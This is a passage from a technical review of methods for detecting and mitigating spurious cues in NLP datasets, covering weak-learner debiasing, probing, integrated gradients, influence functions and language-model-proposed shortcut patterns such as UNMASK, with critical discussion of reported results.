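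Models limited in size and models limited in training data also miss different biases. A small model may be unable to represent a complicated cue, such as a writer's style, however often it occurs. A model trained on little data can represent the cue but may not see enough cases to learn it. Suppose a word appears in a tenth of all hypotheses, and 38% of those are neutral instead of a third. In 2,000 pairs the word would occur about 200 times, with an expected z of 1.4, which could easily arise by chance. In the whole of MNLI the expected z would be about 20. A full-size model trained on everything could learn this correlation, but the data-limited copy probably could not. Both kinds of weak learner would miss a cue that is both complicated and faint, and the substitution claim is partly about such cues.

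Looking at the most confident errors narrows the search further. A word this weakly associated with "neutral" raises that label's logit by only about log(0.38 / 0.31), or 0.2, relative to the other labels. That is too little to produce a confident error by itself, so the word would not show up in a list of the 1,000 worst errors.

The most practical reply to these objections is that product of experts does not require anyone to understand the cue. A shift of 0.2 in the weak learner's logits still enters the sum, so the main model benefits slightly less from learning the same correlation. In principle, the method could therefore suppress thousands of faint cues that nobody has listed. The results on the hard set come closest to testing this, and they are discouraging for TinyBERT and somewhat better for the mixed-capacity ensemble.

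Clark and colleagues also reply that complex biases should matter less because models are less prone to learn them. This is reasonable for a model of fixed size, but a bias that is complex for BERT-base may be easy for a much larger model to learn. In Sun and colleagues' study, for example, the more advanced classifier was much better at detecting authorship.

More recent work suggests that the weak learner need not be small. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) treat every training example that an auxiliary model gets wrong as an exception to some shortcut. When the main model trains on an example that the auxiliary got right, they blend that example's internal representation with that of a randomly chosen exception with the same label. The exception contributes at most half of the blend. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS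 from 62.4% to 75.6% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by only 0.3 points. With T5-3B, a model of about 3 billion parameters, accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%.

The size of the auxiliary model hardly mattered. HANS accuracy was 75.6% with a tiny BERT, 74.8% with BERT-large and 75.3% when the method used the main model's own early errors instead. The method is probably less sensitive to size because it doesn't train the main model to oppose the auxiliary's predictions. If large models can serve as detectors, the method isn't bound to miss cues that only a large model can learn. However, Korakakis and colleagues again measured success on known cues. The tiny BERT caught 95.1% of the known exceptions in MNLI and BERT-large caught 93.9%, but these figures don't account for how many other examples each detector flagged.

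### What remains after debiasing

A model that does better on HANS may still encode word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal representation. One probe predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. They measured how much the probe could compress the answers, with higher compression meaning that the information is easier to extract.

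For overlap in MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.6 to 4.9 for the debiased models, several of which had used TinyBERT or a data-limited BERT as the weak learner. Making one of the debiasing methods stronger also made the cue easier to extract. Improvement on challenge tests correlated positively with how extractable the bias was in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so the weaker ones could be due to chance. On SNLI, however, two debiased models had less extractable overlap than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

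The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because a probe can show that a model encodes a cue but not that it uses the cue to choose a label. Competent readers also need to use overlap and negation, as Joshi and colleagues found, and a main model trained to correct a weak learner's mistakes presumably has to detect the cue that causes them. Still, debiasing seems to change how models use the cue more than whether they represent it. Korakakis and colleagues repeated the probing and again found that most earlier methods made overlap easier to extract than ordinary training did. Their own method scored 2.7, against 2.9 for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs.

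More seriously, debiasing may move a model from one cue to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this by building six datasets with two planted cues each. They debiased BERT against one cue and left the other alone, as would happen if a weak learner had missed it. In one dataset, the model had to recognise synonyms in sentences such as "What the group hate most is the sickness." The targeted cue was a change from "hate" to "like" in pairs with synonyms and to "love" in pairs with antonyms. The hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same added phrase, such as "What we think".

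The table shows how often predictions agreed with each cue before and after product-of-experts training on the three English datasets. A value of 0.5 means the model did not follow the cue. The last column shows accuracy on pairs with neither cue.

| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
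| Pronouns requiring common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Two of the three models had switched almost entirely to the hidden cue, although all three would look much improved on a challenge test for the targeted cue. The pronoun task was too hard for BERT, which remained at chance even without a second cue to switch to.

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Their figures support this for product of experts and a method that gives biased examples less weight, but the third method, which reduces the model's confidence, lowered that reliance in three of the six datasets. They found the same overall pattern with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model. This is direct evidence that a model can replace a measured cue with an unmeasured one while its score on the usual test improves. But the change was caused by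 debiasing during training rather than by greater model size, and real datasets have many cues instead of two.

### Testing models on amplified biases

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that, because it is difficult to find every bias, filtering a dataset can leave subtle biases behind and make them harder to study. For testing purposes, they propose instead training a model only on examples that fit the biases and testing it only on examples that break them.

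They sorted the examples without naming any cue. In the most demanding version, they used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to group similar examples into ten clusters, found the most common label in each cluster and treated MNLI examples with any other label as exceptions. They then trained the much larger RoBERTa-large on the 79% of MNLI that remained after removing the exceptions. Accuracy on the exceptions in the test data fell from 71.9% to 50.5%, while training on a random 79% of the data caused no drop. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, although the sorting method had not been given overlap as a cue. Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test fell by only about two points, averaged over three ways of sorting, so the change would have been hard to see from that score alone.

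The sorting makes failure likely, because it leaves each cluster in the training data with a single label, so no training example contradicts the pattern. Some exceptions may also be mislabelled or unusually hard. The experiment therefore can't show how much RoBERTa-large relies on these patterns after normal training, but it does show that the model's better performance on HANS depended on exceptions in its training data, and that size and pretraining alone were not enough.

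Putting a fifth of the exceptions back recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but adding more helped much less. Reif and Schwartz also trained on the data without exceptions using a version of Utama and colleagues' method that gives less weight to examples the weak learner finds easy. Accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 50.7%. The method works by emphasising the weak learner's mistakes, and few of the useful ones were left in the data.

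## Mining artifacts with attribution scores and influence functions

A weak learner can flag a suspicious example, but people still have to guess which cue made it suspicious. Attribution methods instead examine the trained model. Feature attribution estimates how much each word of an input affected a prediction, and instance attribution estimates how much each training example did. Neither needs a list of suspected cues, so both seem well suited to finding unknown biases, though someone still has to choose which predictions to examine and work out what the high-scoring words or examples have in common.

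### Which words moved the prediction

The simplest word score is a gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show how gradients can mislead in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0. A classifier's output also flattens when it is nearly certain of its answer, so the word that made it certain can get a score close to zero.

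Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the real input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here F is the model's output, such as the probability of contradiction, x is the input, and b is a baseline that stands for missing information. The variable α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In text, each x_i is one number in a word's embedding, the baseline can be all zeros, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path. The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

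Completeness does not determine how to divide credit among features that work together. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while another well-known method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either method somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

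### Which training examples moved it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model once per example would take far too long, so they estimated the change with a formula from statistics. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the prediction, it is

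score(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, t is the prediction under study and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the model's parameters, and ∇L(t) shows which parameters matter for the prediction. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on t after someone removes z and retrains.

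For BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang compute only its product with a vector, without writing out the matrix, and approximate the inverse by repeating that step on random samples of the data. Methods for larger models simplify further. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares one that omits the Hessian, one that estimates it from compressed gradients, and one, called K-FAC, that approximates it layer by layer.

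The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. Researchers usually add a "damping" term to make the calculation work, but this changes what the score means. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) describes the damped score as the model's response to extra weight on an example when the model is kept close to its current predictions and parameters. This response can differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

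### A worked example with "nobody"

In a toy example, a classifier predicts whether a hypothesis is a contradiction based only on whether it contains "nobody" or "outdoors". In the training data, 18 of the 20 hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, as are 40 of the 200 with "outdoors", and none contains both words. Logistic regression with no constant term gives "nobody" a weight of log(18/2) = 2.20 and "outdoors" a weight of log(40/160) = −1.39.

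The premise "Everyone is in the house" entails "Nobody is outdoors." The classifier adds its weights for "nobody" and "outdoors" to get 0.81, which makes the probability of contradiction 69%, so it gets the pair wrong. The probability would be 50% with neither word present. Integrated gradients divides the 19-point difference into +52 for "nobody" and −33 for "outdoors".

The next table shows how removing one training example changes the loss for the answer "contradiction". A positive number means the classifier becomes less confident in its mistake.

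| Training example | Number of examples | Influence estimate | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody", contradiction | 18 | +0.017 | +0.018 |
| "nobody", not a contradiction | 2 | −0.154 | −0.167 |
| "outdoors", contradiction | 40 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| "outdoors", not a contradiction | 160 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The training examples that most strongly support and oppose the prediction all contain "nobody". The two exceptions have the largest scores because the classifier fits them badly, and examples with a high training loss affect the parameters more. Someone who read the top and bottom of the ranking would soon notice the word.

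A faint cue would be much harder to notice. Suppose another word appears in 60,000 hypotheses, 52% of them contradictions. Its weight would be 0.08, so it could shift a prediction by at most two percentage points. Each training example with this word would have less than a thousandth of the influence of a contradiction containing "nobody". The cue could still affect many predictions slightly, but neither method would rank it near the top for any one of them.

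### Influential examples in inference data

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to NLI. To reduce computation, they fine-tuned only the last four layers and the output layer of BERT-base, on 10,000 MNLI pairs labeled "entailment" or "non-entailment". Scoring the training set for one prediction still took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

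They first checked the scores by removing a tenth of the training data and retraining the model from five random starts. Removing the most supportive tenth lowered the model's confidence in its predictions on 30 pairs from HANS, the word-overlap test, by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random tenth changed it by 0.1 points. The examples ranked most supportive therefore do affect the predictions, at least as a group.

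For one pair in HANS, BERT correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager." One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction used "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. That pair has nothing to do with managers or the passive voice, but its two sentences overlap completely. Highlighting words in the test pair could hardly have revealed the role of overlap, because every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise.

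To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence score and fitted a quadratic curve. The coefficient of the squared term is positive if overlap is high among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents. In thousandths, it averaged 3.28 for HANS pairs that BERT judged entailed and 0.65 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. When they negated the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, the overlap coefficient fell from 3.05 to 0.53 and the negation coefficient rose from −1.13 to 0.27, as if the two cues were competing.

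However, the overlap coefficient was just as high (3.30) for HANS pairs that BERT classified as not entailed, where it evidently hadn't followed the overlap rule. Han and colleagues infer that the model detected the overlap in both cases. A simpler explanation is that influence scores are higher for training pairs that resemble the test pair, regardless of what determines the model's answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it. They also knew in advance to measure overlap and negation.

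### Highlighting words inside training examples

Readers must find the pattern in a list of influential examples themselves, which is hard if each example is a long film review. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed highlighting the words in each training example that account for its influence. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the example's words. Other versions replace influence with the similarity between the model's representations of two texts, or train a simple classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least.

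They tested these on two known artifacts. Some film reviews include a rating such as "8/10", and replacing it with an extreme opposite rating flipped 38% of BERT's predictions. For the reviews, the table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. For HANS, it shows how often the top word in the retrieved training pairs appeared in both premise and hypothesis.

| Method | Rating found | Overlap found |
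|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% | – |
| Influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with a simple classifier | 99% | – |

The combinations can work very well, but the one that was best at finding overlap was mediocre at finding ratings, so someone looking for an unknown artifact would not know which to trust.

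Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported artifacts that nobody had described before. In a set of 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, the combined method ranked "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash" highest among misclassified tweets. Masking "you" flipped 13.6% of predictions on tweets that contained it, and masking "!" flipped 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Masking "white" flipped 33.3%, but "white trash" is an insult, so some of that reliance may be reasonable. PMI and the z-test also ranked several of these tokens highly, so counting words would have found some of them.

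The other discovery was in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For a question such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training examples also tended to ask whether one thing was "the same as" another. Rewording the questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. The wording does not predict either answer, so this is more a case of poor understanding than a dataset artifact, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues partly concede. A test that correlates words with labels would not detect it.

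Nine graduate students who worked on language models or machine learning also tried the methods. For each method, each student saw ten misclassified film reviews and tried to name the words the experimenters had planted as cues. The students could test their guesses on the model.

| What students saw | Planted words identified | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
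| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential examples | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole training examples gave up early. The sample is tiny, and the students had help that a real investigator would lack. They knew the artifact was a set of specific words, and they saw only reviews the model had got wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say their biggest caveat is the need for a good validation set. The set can expose a cue only if it contains cases where the cue misleads the model, and those are hard to collect for a cue nobody has thought of.

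### Comparing word rankings across datasets

Attribution finds words that a model relies on, and most of these may be perfectly good evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate the good words from the spurious ones automatically, on the assumption that "great" should matter in any kind of review and "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Their procedure has three steps:

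1. Run a BERT classifier on a dataset and rank words by the attention it pays to them, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank words by the difference, D(w) = I_A(w) − I_B(w).
3. Replace each remaining word with close synonyms and keep it only if accuracy changes noticeably. A synonym should preserve the effect of a genuine word such as "delicious".

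Three crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged spurious.

| After | Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Step 2 | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Step 3 | 32% | 56% | 100% |

Using integrated gradients in step 1 gave similar final figures, 34% for film reviews and 60% for Yelp. That is reassuring, because Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) warn in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that redundant information can distort attention scores. Many of the spurious words in the kitchen reviews were brand names, such as "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". Masking the spurious words during training changed accuracy on other review datasets by −0.2 to +1.4 points, so the model's reliance on them did little measurable harm there.

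The comparison in step 2 fails if both datasets contain the same bias, as SNLI and MNLI do. If "nobody" scored 0.95 on one and 0.93 on the other, the small difference would make the word look as genuine as "great" does in reviews. *UNMASK* objects that the method therefore needs at least one reference dataset without the pattern, which is rarely available when the bias comes from a shared annotation protocol.

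A differently made dataset would solve only part of the problem. Step 2 applies one model to both datasets and compares how much it attends to a word in each, without checking whether the word still predicts the label. "Spielberg" stands out because restaurant reviews rarely mention him, but "to" and "for" are common everywhere. Replacing words with synonyms in step 3 may also fail to expose negation as an artifact. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists "no one" as another strong sign of contradiction in SNLI, so replacing "nobody" with it would probably leave the prediction unchanged.

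### Planted shortcuts that attribution should find

With real data, nobody knows the complete list of words a model relies on, so when an explanation highlights unexpected words, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model really relies on them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created cases with a known answer by adding invented tokens to copies of existing texts and letting the tokens determine the label. The cue was a single token, two tokens that had to appear together, or two tokens whose order determined the label. The resulting models scored nearly 100% on texts with the cue, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the invented tokens had to be the most important words.

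They then checked whether each method ranked these tokens at the top. A precision of 1 means it always did. The table shows the lowest and highest precision over nine combinations of dataset and cue, for BERT and for an older recurrent network (LSTM).

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector (L2) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of its components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
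| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies of the text | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

LIME removes or masks random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. For BERT, the plain gradient worked better than integrated gradients, which have a stronger theoretical basis, but only when the experimenters used the length of the gradient vector as the score. Using the mean of the vector made the method nearly useless. Bastings and colleagues think this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only 12% to 13% of single-token cues in one experiment.

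These cues were about as easy to find as a cue can be, since they were perfectly reliable and appeared in a sixth of the training data. They were also all individual tokens. Bastings and colleagues left out cues such as word overlap because highlighting words shows them poorly, and they doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

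A method can highlight a shortcut perfectly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know which inputs contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of prepubescent children, so that a model estimating age learned to rely on the tag. They compared such models with normal ones using a measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

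For integrated gradients on the hand X-rays, the explanation had a similarity of 0.67 to the tag when the tag was in the image and the model relied on it. The similarity was still 0.46 when the model did not rely on the tag, which could cause a false alarm. On images without the tag, explanations from models that relied on it and models that did not had a similarity of 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. On their scale, 0.35 means that the explanations differed considerably, but an investigator would usually have no normal model for comparison, and the difference would not identify the tag, which is absent from these images. All the methods had trouble with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

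Their study of 200 users tests the conclusion more directly. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
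| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made uninformed users more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Influential images also lowered a normal model's rating to 3, so some of the doubt was unrelated to the shortcut. Only the last method led informed users to reject the faulty models, and it works only if someone names the suspicious concept in advance.

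*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Both papers concern images, and words may be easier to recognise as cues than patches of pixels. The nine students who searched for planted words did better with highlights than Adebayo and colleagues' users, but the students knew what kind of cue to look for.

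### Attribution in larger language models

The 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It found that patterns of influence vary significantly with model size, so results from a small model may not apply to a large one. It examined pretrained models, so it does not show how later training shapes an assistant's answers.

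It is still unclear whether such scores find the right examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given property (a grammatical construction or a fact), to check whether the model had learned the property from those sentences and whether influence functions identified them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often did not contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation. In earlier work that they review, on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that people could pick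 whichever method supports their preferred claim.

Recent work on word attribution scores has mostly looked for cues that researchers already had in mind. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect in GPT-2 to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads shifted the model towards a label as soon as they detected the name. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models to recognise relations between entities, and tested whether the classifiers depended on giveaway words. A word's attribution correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with how typical the word was of the relation, so giveaway words did not seem to drive the classifiers' decisions.

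*DBR* (2025), a method for reducing shortcut use, simply treats the words with the highest integrated gradients as shortcuts. This is risky, since crowdworkers judged only 2% of the top film-review words from Wang and colleagues' first step to be spurious.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports a previously unknown dataset artifact. The closest is an experiment described by Sindlinger and colleagues, in which other researchers used influence functions to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction itself. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Influence functions can therefore find useful training examples that a search for known patterns would miss, but these examples were indirect evidence for a real rule of grammar rather than an artifact.

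## Language models that propose shortcuts, and edits that test them

Since 2022, researchers have used language models to look for cues that people must find themselves when they use attribution methods. The models read examples and propose a pattern, described in words or code. Researchers can then use statistics to test whether the pattern predicts the label, and edit examples to test whether a trained model depends on it.

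Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five sentences from each of two groups and had it complete a statement about how they differed. Repeating this with other samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then compared 400 random pairs of sentences, one from each group, to check how often each description held. In 76% of 54 classification tasks, at least one of the top five descriptions from the best version of the system was close to a human one. For a smaller GPT-3 with no fine-tuning or checking, the figure was 7%.

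The system rediscovered MNLI's negation cue. It also corrected a common misunderstanding about SUBJ, a dataset that several research groups had used to test whether programs can tell subjective from objective text. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which matches how the dataset's creators had collected the text.

For a set of spam messages, the system proposed that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues gave a RoBERTa-large spam filter ten of their own research messages containing links, and it labelled all ten as spam. When they removed the links, a simple counterfactual edit, it labelled none as spam. But the model that checked descriptions was unreliable at spotting hyperlinks, which a line of code can detect perfectly.

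### How UNMASK works

*UNMASK*, a program by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, has the language model write that line of code. Each proposal is a boolean expression, which is either true or false of any input. On MNLI, the program works as follows:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidates.
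2. **Cleaning.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary. After merging near-duplicates, the program had 172 patterns left.
3. **Statistics.** Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a pattern would favour a label this strongly by chance. The program runs it on 70% of the pairs, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Patterns must pass again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The program keeps the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage (the share of the label's examples that have the pattern).
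4. **Screening.** The program looks at examples that have the pattern but a different label. It continues only if the trained classifier predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
5. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label.
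6. **Measurement.** For each edited example, the program computes

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. The classifier counts as using the pattern if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level.

### One pattern through all the stages

One pattern GPT-4o proposed is a premise containing "always", "all" or "every" paired with a hypothesis containing "never", "none" or "no". The published rates imply that only six of the 1,500 pairs in the second statistical test had this pattern, and that five of those were contradictions. The odds ratio is then (5/495) / (1/999), or about 10, close to the paper's figure of 10.01. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.018, supposedly corrected for multiple testing, but the uncorrected test gives the same value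 for five out of six. Despite this weak evidence, the pattern ranked first of the ten, because the ranking weights the odds ratio and coverage equally.

The pattern passed the screening for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In one of the pairs GPT-4o then edited, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form but "all" the stone towers are Hindu. The hypothesis is that neither kind of temple may be a pagoda "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deleted "all" and wrote that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown", which left the pair a contradiction.

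This edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, including the general one for negation. The program attributes the whole change in probability to each one, which exaggerates the effect of any single pattern. But "cannot" is also a negation, and it passed the check only because the code's list of negation words omits it, so the edit may not have removed much of the cue.

With 27 distinct edited pairs, BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 7.4 points on average, but the changes varied too much to be significant (p = 0.11). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the pattern. A safer conclusion is that the test was inconclusive, since they calculate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The general negation pattern produced a similar drop of 7.9 points, but it passed the test because it had 421 edited pairs.

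### Results on MNLI

BERT used nine of the ten patterns by the program's criteria, and RoBERTa used six.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
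| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
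| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

Nearly all of these are versions of known cues (overlap, negation and sentence length), which were probably described in GPT-4o's training data. The prompt asked for spurious patterns in an inference dataset, so GPT-4o could have recalled these cues from the literature even without seeing the labels. The result shows that the pipeline works on known cues, but it is weaker evidence of how the pipeline would do on a dataset that nobody has studied.

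The pattern with the largest effect is a weak predictor. When two sentences share more than two words, the pair is an entailment 39% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. BERT may rely heavily on this weak but very common cue. But cutting the overlap to two words often means rewriting most of the hypothesis, so part of the drop could come from the other changes.

The program would miss many of the faint cues that the substitution claim is about. If 38% of a common word's occurrences are in neutral pairs, its odds ratio is only about 1.25, so the program would reject it no matter how much data it had. The program also can't find cues that don't fit in a line of code, such as a topic or a writer's style.

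Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to train less biased models. A product of experts built on the patterns, with extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. A simpler version raised BERT's accuracy to 63.8%, compared with 60.5% when single words ranked by PMI replaced the patterns. The patterns' advantage over single words is uncertain because the PMI figure comes from one training run and BERT's score varied by about four points between runs.

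### Sentiment, toxic comments and preferred answers

On two sets of film reviews, the program selected patterns such as the presence of "awful" or "horrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns on the first set and eight on the second had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing them changed its probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

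BERT may still respond to the word "awful" despite this result. The edit has to keep the review negative, so it replaces the word with other negative wording, which BERT evidently responds to as well. The result is still useful as a partial control, because it suggests that rewording by GPT-4o does not in itself make a classifier less confident, at least for sentiment and in a single training run.

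CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for which of eight identity groups each one mentions. The program had no access to the identity labels, but six of its ten patterns contained words for the groups. Together, these patterns covered every group except "male" and "female". The top ten words by PMI were all insults and covered none of the groups.

BERT and RoBERTa both used all ten patterns, with drops of 24 to 67 points when GPT-4o removed co-occurring patterns together. The largest drop was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "awful" is part of what makes a review negative, so someone still has to judge which cues are legitimate.

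Worst-group accuracy on this dataset is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored slightly lower than BERT (55.66% versus 58.97%), though it did much better on HANS. A model that does better on a test for one known cue can therefore do worse on a test for another.

That only weakly supports the substitution claim. Both models are base-size and differ mainly in pretraining. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining made RoBERTa absorb the demographic shortcuts more deeply, but their edits don't show this. Removing racial and ethnic identifiers lowered the probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points for BERT and 47.8 for RoBERTa, and the drops were similarly close for the other identity patterns.

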